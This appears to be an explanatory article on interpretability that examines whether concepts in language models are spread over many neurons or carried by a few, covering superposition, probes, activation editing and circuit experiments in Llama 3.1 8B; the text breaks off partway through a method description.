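# Dense and sparse concept directions in neural networks: when editing needs many neurons and when one is enough

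## Neurons, concept directions and ways of editing them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Between layers, the input is represented only by a long list of numbers called activations, so these numbers must encode anything a language model has detected about a sentence, such as that it is in French, that its subject is plural or that its tone is angry. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have long asked whether such a concept is encoded in a few of these numbers or in nearly all of them. The answer determines how to edit the concept, because changing one number is enough if that number alone encodes it, but has almost no effect if thousands encode it jointly.

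Researchers hold roughly three views on how many neurons a concept involves. Some expect most concepts to be spread over many neurons, while others find that a few neurons often suffice. A third group thinks concepts are sparse only in units created by extra training. All three groups use the same few objects in their arguments.

### Activations, MLP layers and the residual stream

An activation vector is the list of numbers at one place in the network for one input, treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. Bau's course notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), describe each neuron as a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. If every neuron stood for one independent concept, the concepts would lie along these axes, at right angles to each other. In the 1980s, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued instead for distributed representations,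 in which each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately:

n = φ(W_in x + b_in)

MLP(x) = W_out n + b_out

Here x is the incoming vector, with d numbers. Each row of W_in, the input weights, acts as a template, and the multiplication measures how well x matches it. The nonlinearity φ then acts on each result separately. ReLU, the simplest choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, and GPT-2 uses a smoother version. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) defines a neuron as one entry of n, the vector that φ outputs. (In older work on vision models, "neuron" means one convolutional filter.) W_out, the output weights, turns the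 neurons back into d numbers. The standard design described in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) has 4d neurons. Without φ, the whole layer would reduce to a single linear map plus a constant.

The residual stream is the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream after layer i as r_i = r_(i−1) + a_i + m_i, where a_i is the attention output and m_i is the MLP output. The sum starts from the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model.

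The MLP output is a sum over neurons, MLP(x) = n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + … + b_out, where n_i is the activation of neuron i and w_i is its output-weight vector, a column of the output matrix. Each w_i has d entries, and in an ordinary trained model hardly any of them are exactly zero. For example, if a neuron has activation 2 and output weights (0.3, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1), setting its activation to zero shifts the residual stream by (−0.6, 0.4, −0.8, −0.2), which changes every coordinate. Editing a single neuron is therefore as sparse as possible among neurons but dense among residual coordinates. Conversely, changing one residual coordinate alters the input of nearly every neuron in the next MLP.

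The literature uses "neuron" loosely. For example, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) uses it for single axes of the residual stream. "Coordinate" is a safer word for these axes because they behave differently from MLP neurons.

### Concept directions and two ways to get one

A concept direction is a vector v along which the presence or strength of a concept varies. For an activation vector h, the dot product h·v measures the concept. This relies on the hypothesis, described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), that an activation vector is the sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. A concept may be a very complicated function of the input text, but the activations must depend linearly on the concept strengths. Not every concept fits this hypothesis.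 *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work on concepts that take up several dimensions or follow a curve.

The difference of means is the easier of the two common estimates. Collect activations for inputs with the concept and for inputs without it, average each group, and subtract:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

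The alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from the activations h as p = sigmoid(w·h + b). Training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labels, and the weight vector w then serves as the direction. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes both methods of getting a vector to add to a model's activations.

The difference of means and the best probe often give different directions, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose the first neuron's activation is the concept (0 or 1) plus some noise, and the second neuron's is the same noise alone. The noise averages out, so the difference of means is (1, 0), which correctly reflects that only the first neuron changes with the concept. The best probe has weights proportional to (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron cancels the noise. Half the probe's weight is therefore on a neuron that carries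 no information about the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) runs a similar two-dimensional simulation, with the same outcome. If the noise is large, examples with and without the concept overlap heavily along the difference of means, but the probe still separates them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows a case of this pattern in real activations.

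In large models, a probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the activation pattern, Cov(h)w, which corrects the weights for correlations among the activations. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether copying a hidden state from the model's written-out reasoning into a run that answers directly would produce the right answer. The median cosine between the probe weights and the pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The pattern and the difference of means were almost identical in direction, with a cosine of 0.99. The probe weights were also less stable than the difference of means. Across five versions trained on overlapping sets of questions, the least similar pair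 of probes had a median cosine of 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means.

The probe finds the direction along which a concept is easiest to read, while the difference of means finds how the activations change with the concept. According to Fel and colleagues, the difference of means does this only if the concept shifts activations along a fixed direction and other factors are controlled. For example, if the French examples in a sample are mostly recipes, the difference of means will point partly towards food.

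### Dense or sparse, but in which basis?

A direction is sparse if a few axes carry most of its weight and dense if many do. Whether a direction is sparse or dense depends on the choice of axes, called the basis, and rotating the basis can align an axis with any single direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation can make individual neurons respond to several concepts while the concept directions stay at right angles, so such neurons are not by themselves proof of superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions.

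The neuron axes are special because φ acts on each of them separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on which axes the nonlinearity acts along, so the architecture singles those axes out. Such a set of axes is called a privileged basis. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a privileged basis makes single neurons more likely to mean something on their own, though it doesn't guarantee that they do. Elhage and colleagues call it a minimal condition for the question of whether a neuron is interpretable to make sense.

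The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity, and layers read from it and write to it through full matrices. One could therefore rotate the stream and every matrix that touches it to match, changing the coordinates without changing the function the network computes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) concludes that there is no reason to expect sparse concepts in the residual stream, apart from quirks of optimization.

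Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that 20 to 60 residual coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model sometimes took extreme values. In theory, a concept should contribute about 1/√d of its magnitude to each coordinate, which is under 3% at this model's width of d = 1,280. With a normalization step that treats all directions alike, rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so the computation did not need those axes. Training with a different random rotation at every read from and write to the residual stream worked as well as normal training, and the extreme values mostly went away. Elhage and colleagues were left suspecting Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, replaced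 Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent in small language models and found no privileged residual basis.

De Varda and colleagues measured how much of a privileged basis the residual stream has in 12 trained language models. Across 627 sentences, they matched each coordinate of one model to the most correlated coordinate of another and averaged the correlations. The average was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This difference is tiny, but it had the same sign in every pair of models and grew during training. The best rotation they could learn gave far higher correlations than the models' own axes. It is therefore fair to say that the residual stream largely, but not entirely, lacks a privileged basis.

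### Five kinds of edit

In the table, n_i is a neuron's activation, h is any activation vector (in the hidden layer or the residual stream), v is a concept direction and W is a weight matrix.

| Edit | Rule | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a neuron | n_i becomes 0, or its average over a dataset | one neuron |
| Scaling a neuron | n_i becomes α n_i | one neuron |
| Adding a direction | h becomes h + αv | every axis on which v has weight |
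| Projecting a direction out | h becomes h − (h·v)v, with v of length 1 | every axis on which v has weight |
| Rank-one weight change | W becomes W + u kᵀ | stored weights, for every later input |

It matters whether an ablation sets a neuron to zero or to its average. Arora and colleagues use the average in their main tests because a zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Scaling a neuron by α = 0 is the same as zero ablation, and a negative α reverses the neuron's contribution. Steering usually means adding a direction while the model runs. This shifts the activations by the same amount for every input, whether or not the concept is present, whereas projecting out a direction subtracts exactly the amount given by h·v.

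A rank-one change adds a matrix u kᵀ to a layer's weights. This matrix has u_a k_b in row a and column b, so multiplying it by the hidden vector n gives u times the number k·n. The edited layer adds the direction u in proportion to how strongly the neurons match the pattern k. If k has a single nonzero entry, the edit changes the output weights of one neuron. Projecting v out of everything an MLP's output weights produce is also a rank-one change, with u = −v and k_i = w_i·v, the amount that neuron i contributes along v. This edit changes the output weights of every neuron that contributes along v, so a single direction in the residual stream can involve most of a hidden layer.

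### Four neurons

Take a hidden layer of four neurons and a concept present at strength 2.

In the first case, one neuron carries the concept. The direction is v = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the activations are (2, 0, 0, 0), so the reading is 2. Setting the first neuron to zero lowers the reading to 0, while zeroing any other neuron doesn't change it.

If all four neurons carry the concept equally, the direction is v = (½, ½, ½, ½), again of length 1, and the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1). The reading is still 2. Zeroing the first neuron changes the activations to (0, 1, 1, 1) and lowers the reading to 1.5, three quarters of its original value. A classifier with its threshold halfway, at 1, still detects the concept. If 4,000 neurons shared the concept equally, zeroing one would lower the reading by 0.025%.

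Suppose a second, unrelated concept lies along (½, ½, −½, −½), at a right angle to the first. Zeroing one neuron weakened the target concept by a quarter, but it also changed the second concept's reading from 0 to −0.5.

Changing a single neuron could still bring the shared concept to zero, but its activation would have to go from 1 to −3, a value that a ReLU neuron never produces. The reading of the unrelated concept would then be −2, as large in magnitude as the shared concept's original reading. Projecting v out gives (0, 0, 0, 0) and leaves the unrelated concept at 0, but it changes all four neurons.

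If the first of a new set of axes points along (½, ½, ½, ½), the shared concept has coordinates (2, 0, 0, 0), as in the one-neuron case. Zeroing the first new coordinate is the same as projecting v out of the old coordinates. It is hard to find useful axes without knowing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. When it succeeds, a concept that is dense across neurons is represented by one or a few features, which can be ablated or scaled like neurons.

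## The case that concepts are spread over many neurons

A network with one neuron for each concept would be easy to edit, but most of its neurons would be inactive most of the time, and what it learned about one concept would not carry over to similar ones. Connectionists, who model thinking with networks of simple units, gave these reasons for sharing neurons among concepts decades before large language models existed.

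### The arguments from 1986

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) illustrates generalisation with a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees have their own unit, the network strengthens that unit's connections, and nothing changes for gorillas. If chimpanzees and gorillas are instead similar patterns over the same units, strengthening the connections from the units active for chimpanzees also changes the effect of the gorilla pattern. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it mainly corrects the connections from units that all apes share, so liking onions remains associated with the units that distinguish chimpanzees.

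Their capacity argument concerns units that encode a point's position. Each unit switches on when the point is inside its zone. As the point moves along a line, the pattern of active units changes at every zone boundary, so accuracy depends on how many zones the line crosses. With n zones of radius r in a k-dimensional space, accuracy is proportional to n r^(k−1). Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, even though each unit becomes less specific. This works only if few points are present at once.

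To show that such a network can tolerate damage, Hinton and colleagues trained a small one to map 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units, each involved in many words. It reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing one intermediate unit typically caused a few more errors on several words instead of wiping out one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were the exact meaning of another word. In another test, adding noise to the connections cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The network recovered quickly when retrained, and even words left out of the retraining improved, because the same weights encoded all the words.

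Sharing units could cause confusion between words, and Hinton and colleagues calculated how often. Suppose each intermediate unit responds to a set of w words and supports every element of meaning that any of those words has. An element switches on only if all u active units support it. If a fraction p of words have a given element, the chance that it switches on wrongly is

f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

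If each unit is shared by 20 words and each word activates 10 units, the chance that a word wrongly activates an element of meaning it lacks is about 2.5 in 100 million when 1% of words have that element, but 86% when 20% do. Words can therefore share units without frequent errors only if each element of meaning is rare.

Smolensky made a more abstract argument in the same two-volume collection, edited by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986). He treated the activities of single units and the patterns over many units as two descriptions of one state. The two descriptions are equally good only in a purely linear network, which has no privileged basis.

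### More concepts than neurons

A layer with 4,096 neurons can have only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. A language model can probably distinguish far more concepts than that, counting people, places, idioms and programming functions. Elhage and colleagues remark that language models contain information about several members of their team, who presumably come up far less than once per million tokens. Either a network leaves out most of these concepts or their directions overlap.

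The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, one can draw about 120,000 random directions before expecting one pair with a cosine beyond ±0.1. Raising the limit to ±0.15 increases that number to about 60 billion.

A network cannot use all of these directions, because overlapping directions interfere. If two concepts have a cosine of 0.1, the presence of one adds 0.1 to the reading of the other. Elhage and colleagues bound the number of concepts using compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero vector from a few measurements. If each concept is present with probability q, the maximum number is proportional to m / (q log(1/q)), where m is the number of dimensions. This maximum grows only linearly with m but rises steeply as concepts get rarer. Lowering q from 10% to 0.1% raises it about 33-fold.

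In the simplest case, a network stores two concepts in one dimension, the first as +1 and the second as −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first concept and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are present. If the concepts are independent and each is present 10% of the time, both are present only 1% of the time. Shi and colleagues note that as the concepts get rarer, the share of variance that this ReLU readout misses goes to zero, whereas any linear readout misses at least half the variance of each concept. Superposition therefore depends on rare concepts and on a nonlinearity that removes the interference.

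### What the toy networks learned

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements by itself. Their toy network compresses n artificial concepts into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i of the matrix is the direction of concept i. Each concept is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. (Elhage and colleagues call concepts with high S sparse, but "rare" avoids confusion with sparse directions.) Training minimizes the squared error, with a weight I_i for the importance of each concept. Without the ReLU, the loss has two competing terms:

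L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j (W_i·W_j)²

The first term is smallest when every concept has a direction of length 1, and the second penalizes overlap. In this linear version, representing more concepts than there are dimensions never lowers the loss, so the network represents only the m most important ones. When only one concept is present, the ReLU changes the second term by setting negative interference to zero, so that interference adds nothing to the loss. A slightly negative bias b also removes small positive interference.

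Networks trained to represent five concepts in two dimensions behaved as this analysis predicts. When the concepts were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in separate dimensions and left out the others. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it arranged all five in a pentagon. The transitions between leaving a concept out, storing it in superposition and representing it in its own dimension were sharp.

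In a larger test with 400 equally important concepts and 30 dimensions, the network again paired concepts in opposite directions, using half a dimension per concept over a wide range of concept rarity. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this neat geometry is specific to the toy model. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results, though Redwood's phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions.

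Later toy models show that crowding also depends on how a network is trained. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), networks with 1,000 concepts represented frequent concepts better than rarer ones. Weight decay, a training term that usually shrinks weights, changed the degree of superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives all concepts equal importance. It describes a partial phase in which directions already overlap but the network still doesn't represent some concepts.

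These networks have no nonlinearity on h and therefore no privileged basis, so their results don't apply to single neurons. To study single neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a second version with h = ReLU(Wx), using ten concepts and five neurons. When concepts were present at least half the time, every concept the network represented had its own neuron. When they were present at most 4% of the time, superposition made every neuron polysemantic, but each concept's direction still involved only two neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten such pairs. Elhage and colleagues would expect a denser code with more concepts, but they didn't show one.

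A weakness of the second version is that the hidden ReLU doesn't help with the task, and the network bypasses it where possible. A third version had to compute the absolute value of 100 concepts with 40 neurons, which does require the ReLU. Each neuron handled a single concept when concepts were present at least 30% of the time. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. At frequencies in between, the layer contained both kinds of neuron, and the most important concepts tended to have their own neurons.

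### Reading a concept from a crowded layer

If directions are dense, single neurons are very poor readouts. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and every concept has a random direction of length 1. (Activations can then be negative, unlike those of ReLU neurons, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.) The target concept v₀ and 20 others are present, all at strength 1:

h = v₀ + v₁ + … + v₂₀

A dense readout takes the dot product with v₀:

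h·v₀ = 1 + v₁·v₀ + … + v₂₀·v₀

The signal is 1. Each of the other 20 terms has a typical size of 1/√4096 = 1/64 and a random sign, so their sum has a typical size of about √20/64 ≈ 0.07. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 14.

In a single neuron, the target contributes about 1/64 ≈ 0.016 to the activation, while the other 20 concepts again contribute about 0.07. The ratio of signal to noise is 0.22, so the activation mostly reflects the other concepts. Choosing the neuron with the largest weight raises the ratio to only about 0.8, because the largest of 4,096 random weights is about 3.7 times the typical size. Reading k typical neurons gives a ratio of √(k/20), so the signal equals the noise at 20 neurons and is three times as large at 180.

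This calculation assumes dense directions and doesn't show that real networks have them. If every concept lay along its own neuron, it could be read perfectly from that neuron alone. Assuming random directions may also exaggerate the noise. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, concepts that tended to occur together had directions at nearly right angles, and concepts that never occurred together had opposite ones. With this arrangement, concepts interfere mostly in combinations that rarely occur.

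An unlucky combination of concepts, however, can interfere much more than average. Among 100,000 random directions, the 20 closest to the target have cosines of about 0.06 with it. If exactly those 20 concepts are present, they add about 1.2 to the reading, more than the signal. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear readout that works for every combination needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to the square of the number of concepts present. Sparse optimization, which searches for a small set of concepts that explains the whole activation vector, needs a number proportional only to the number of concepts itself, up to a logarithmic factor. How many concepts fit in a layer therefore depends on how the rest of the network reads them.

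Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more neurons to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. Counting nearly orthogonal directions will therefore overestimate how many concepts a network can compute with.

### Composition, superposition and rotation

The arguments from 1986 treat generalisation and capacity as two benefits of the same kind of code. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that they come from different kinds, which he calls composition and superposition. His examples are colored shapes, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colors and four shapes, there are 16 objects to encode:

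| Code | Neurons | How the code represents "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16, one per colored shape | no neuron of its own, but four neurons for red shapes |
| Compositional | 8, one per color and one per shape | one neuron |
| Maximal superposition | 4, each object a different on-off pattern | usually nothing that a linear readout can pick out |
| Compositional, then rotated | 8 | a direction across most or all of the neurons |

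In the compositional code, a red square is represented by two neurons, but the concept "red" is still represented by only one. This code generalises because anything the network learns about red applies to every red shape. The chimpanzee example needs only this kind of sharing, because one neuron could stand for "ape" and others for what is specific to chimpanzees.

Olah explains the tradeoff between letting concepts combine freely and storing many of them. Four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 states. Four concepts that must combine freely use all 16, but the same neurons can store 16 unrelated items if only one is ever present. Real concepts fall between these extremes because most combinations are rare, so the states they would need can represent other concepts. For instance, neurons A and B together can mean green while D and E together mean square.

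Rotation also produces dense directions, but Olah considers this trivial because rotating back recovers one neuron per concept. Concepts share neurons because of crowding only in superposition, and no rotation can undo that. A dense direction alone is therefore not evidence of crowding. The weights of a linear probe can also be misleading. In the local code, a probe for "red" works by adding up the activations of four neurons, although Olah would not say that the network has a concept of red.

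### Evidence from trained networks

The best-known early evidence that single neurons are no more meaningful than random directions came from image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the held-out images that most activated a given unit in a high layer. They then found the top images for random directions, ranking images by the dot product of their activations with a random vector. In both a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, which classifies photographs, the top images for a random direction had as much in common as the top images for a unit. For example, one random direction in the digit network picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information is in the whole space of activations rather than in the individual units.

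Szegedy and colleagues judged the similarity by eye, however, without a numerical score. Comparing top images is also a lenient test, because the images that score highest along a direction may resemble each other even if the network doesn't use that direction. They note that the method doesn't explain the network's behavior on other images. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a later finding that unit directions match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do, which contradicts the strong reading of the 2013 result. More direct tests came from Net2Vec, which fits weights over many filters for each concept, and from studies that delete selective units.

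The weaker claim that many neurons serve several concepts has better support. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists several studies that found polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, in vision models. It also lists a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Elhage and colleagues point out that InceptionV1, another image classifier, has more polysemantic neurons in later layers. This fits their theory if later layers detect rarer things, such as floppy ears instead of edges. But neurons would also be polysemantic if the concept directions were rotated relative to them, and nobody has a list of a trained network's true concepts to check whether they outnumber its neurons.

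### The localist reply

Some psychologists never accepted that concepts must be distributed. Page (2000), in *Connectionist Modelling in Psychology*, defended localist models, in which some units each stand for one concept, although distributed patterns may feed into them. Such models can generalise, because an unfamiliar input partly activates the units of several similar concepts. They can also survive damage if each concept has several duplicate units. Hinton and colleagues had already conceded much of the point about generalisation in 1986, when they wrote that if activation spreads from one local unit to its neighbours, the result is hard to distinguish from a distributed code.

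Researchers had recorded human neurons that responded to pictures of one celebrity and to almost nothing else in the test set. In *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells*, Bowers (2009) argued that such findings are compatible with one neuron representing one person.

Critics answered that a test set is too small to show that a neuron is dedicated to one concept. Suppose a neuron responds to 1% of the people and objects someone knows. In a test with 100 pictures, it will respond to about one and appear dedicated to it. If the person knows 10,000 people and objects, the same neuron responds to about 100 of them. The same criticism applies to artificial neurons. The few examples that activate a neuron most strongly can look coherent even though other things activate it more weakly. Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern in their absolute-value network, where many neurons had a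 large weight for one concept and smaller weights for others.

Neither side's evidence rules out a middle position, in which a concept uses several neurons and shares each with a few other concepts, as in the toy network that assigned a pair of neurons to each concept. Duplicate neurons for one concept would also make its direction less sparse, even though each neuron would represent only that concept.

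### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts need more than one direction, contrary to the assumption so far. Engels and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A circle is two-dimensional, so no single direction can represent it. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal angles, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate and differ only in the second. Even if each axis of the plane were a single neuron, reading the day would take both neurons.

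Steering with a fixed direction also can't move every day forward by one. Adding (−0.38, 0.78) moves Monday to Tuesday, but adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is still closer in angle to Thursday than to Friday. To move every day forward by one, an edit has to rotate the activations within the plane.

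## The case that a few neurons are enough

The arguments for dense codes show that a network can spread each concept over many neurons, but not how many neurons a trained language model uses for a given behavior. Earlier evidence that a few may be enough included a neuron that tracked sentiment, probes that worked with a handful of neurons, and "knowledge neurons" that seemed to express particular facts. Since 2025, stronger evidence has come from experiments that change small sets of units in current models and measure the effect on the output.

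### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for the network's behavior on one task. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with about 459,000 MLP neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers). The task was to continue a sentence with a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". Each sentence opening is paired with one whose subject differs in number, such as "The secretary near the cars". The openings follow four templates, with 300 pairs per template for finding a circuit and 40 more for testing it.

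The measure of behavior, m, is the model's score (logit) for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form. To test a circuit C, Arora and colleagues set every neuron outside C to its average activation and measured m(C). They also did the reverse, setting only the neurons in C to their averages, which gives m(without C). Two scores compare these values with m(all), for the intact model, and m(none), for the model with every neuron at its average:

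faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(without C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so despite the name, lower completeness is better. Suppose the model favors the correct verb by 5 when intact and by 1 when all neurons are set to their averages. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, the completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. Both scores are necessary because a second group of neurons may do the same job as the circuit. The circuit alone would then still be faithful, but ablating it would change little, and completeness would be near 1. The attention layers keep running in all these tests, so the scores measure only the part of the behavior that depends on MLP neurons.

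Ablating 459,000 neurons one at a time would take too long, so Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect with a version of integrated gradients. For each pair of sentences, they multiplied the difference between the neuron's two activations by the average slope of m with respect to that neuron, taken over ten steps between the two values. The circuit of size k consists of the k neurons with the highest estimates.

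### Why activations give smaller circuits than outputs

Earlier circuit studies compared learned features, such as SAE features, with the coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues also tested the activations n, before the output weights mix them. At similar faithfulness and completeness, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. The gap was about the same size in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google.

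Such a gap can arise even if a concept is perfectly sparse. Suppose one neuron signals that the subject is plural, and its 4,096 output weights are random. A circuit of activations needs only this neuron, while a circuit of output coordinates has to capture a signal spread over all 4,096. If later layers read the signal along the neuron's own output direction, each coordinate contributes in proportion to the square of the neuron's weight on it. The 41 largest coordinates then preserve only about 8% of the signal, and preserving 90% takes about 1,800. Each coordinate also carries contributions from the other 14,335 neurons in the layer, so a circuit of outputs retains a lot of unrelated activity.

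Arora and colleagues give the same reason in general terms, which is that activations, unlike outputs, have a privileged basis. Consistent with this explanation, the estimated effects varied more among activations than among outputs and had more extreme values, so the top few accounted for more of the total. The top activations also came from many layers, whereas the top output coordinates were concentrated in the last two. Measuring outputs can therefore lead researchers to conclude that a behavior is dense even when only a few neurons produce it.

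With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. A better attribution method called RelP closed this gap. Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron's activation is a product of two numbers:

n = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

SiLU is a smooth nonlinearity and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. RelP computes slopes with the nonlinear parts of the model (the attention pattern, the divisor in each normalization step and the factor by which SiLU scales its input) fixed at their values for the sentence in question. It also halves the slopes that pass through a product ab, because crediting a and b each with the whole product would count it twice. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten.

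With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP only selects the neurons, and the ablation tests use the original model. The circuits found with integrated gradients were therefore larger partly because of the search method. Even 200 could be more than necessary, since taking the top k estimates doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

The count includes a neuron once for each token position where it appears in the circuit, so one layer 19 neuron that responds to plural subjects is counted three times for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Many of the other neurons also have plausible roles. At the subject and the word after it, the circuit mostly contains middle-layer neurons related to a noun's grammatical number, including one in layer 17 that is active on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb,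 it mostly contains late-layer neurons related to the verb's number.

All this evidence comes from four sentence templates in which only grammatical number varies. Arora and colleagues also found small circuits when they ran RelP on single sentences instead of pairs, but those sentences came from the same templates. A circuit for agreement in ordinary text, where the subject can be ambiguous or far from the verb, could be considerably larger.

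### From Dallas to Austin

A second experiment used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 such questions and traced a circuit for each, keeping every neuron whose estimated effect was at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens. They removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active in every dataset, at many positions.

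The circuit for Dallas had 257 neurons. Using automatically generated descriptions of what activates each neuron, Arora and colleagues picked out 23 and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| "Capital" | 6 |
| "State" | 6 |
| "Dallas" | 2 |
| "Texas" | 2 |
| "Say a capital" | 4 |
| "Say Austin" | 3 |

They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model still named state capitals, but of other states.

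Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. Some of the remaining 234 neurons may have served the same function, or the group's descriptions may have matched the word "state" even though the answer to this question did not depend on those neurons. The five successes are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Arora and colleagues chose the scaling factor separately for each group. They also selected just 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions out of 257, which leaves most of the circuit unexplained.

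The best evidence for single neurons comes from neuron 8079 in layer 23, a member of the "say a capital" group. Its description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled this neuron alone, by factors from 0 to 2, on all 50 questions. On most of them, scaling could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas. The model still identified the state but no longer went on to name its capital. Editing one neuron therefore had a specific and predictable effect in a current type of model, without any extra training. But the edit didn't work on every question, and they tested the neuron only on questions about capitals.

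A neuron can be important for one task and still be active in unrelated text. In a further experiment with 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues searched for neurons whose estimated effect depended on the last digit of the sum. They found at least one very selective neuron for each digit. One neuron in layer 28 had a larger estimated effect for sums ending in 7 than for other sums in 99% of comparisons. Its automatic description is about years in discussions of US presidents, not addition. The description of another neuron, almost perfectly selective for sums ending in 1, is about the word "and" before lists. The descriptions may be poor, but they suggest that a small circuit can consist of neurons that also do other things, as the theory of superposition predicts.

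### Switching on a task with 4 to 64 changes

Circuits show how few neurons a model needs for something it already does. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) examines how few changes can make a model do something it otherwise wouldn't. A model that sees only "Q: Ecuador, A:" rarely answers with the capital, but it does after ten examples of countries and their capitals. Ernst and colleagues tried to get the same effect without the examples by changing a few activations at the last token.

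They use "neurons" to mean the activations they changed, which are the numbers that attention heads output before a matrix maps them into the residual stream. Each attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel. Qwen 3 8B, the largest of their three models, has 147,456 of these head outputs.

Their method has four steps:

1. Average every head output over prompts with ten examples and over prompts with none, and subtract. This gives a difference a′ for each output.
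2. Multiply a′ by the slope of the correct answer's score, computed with rules similar to RelP's, and start with the n outputs for which the product is largest.
3. Adjust the strength of each change with an optimization algorithm that may also swap outputs in and out, as long as no more than n are changed. Repeat this from ten starting points, for up to 50 steps each.
4. Add the resulting changes whenever the model runs on a new prompt without examples.

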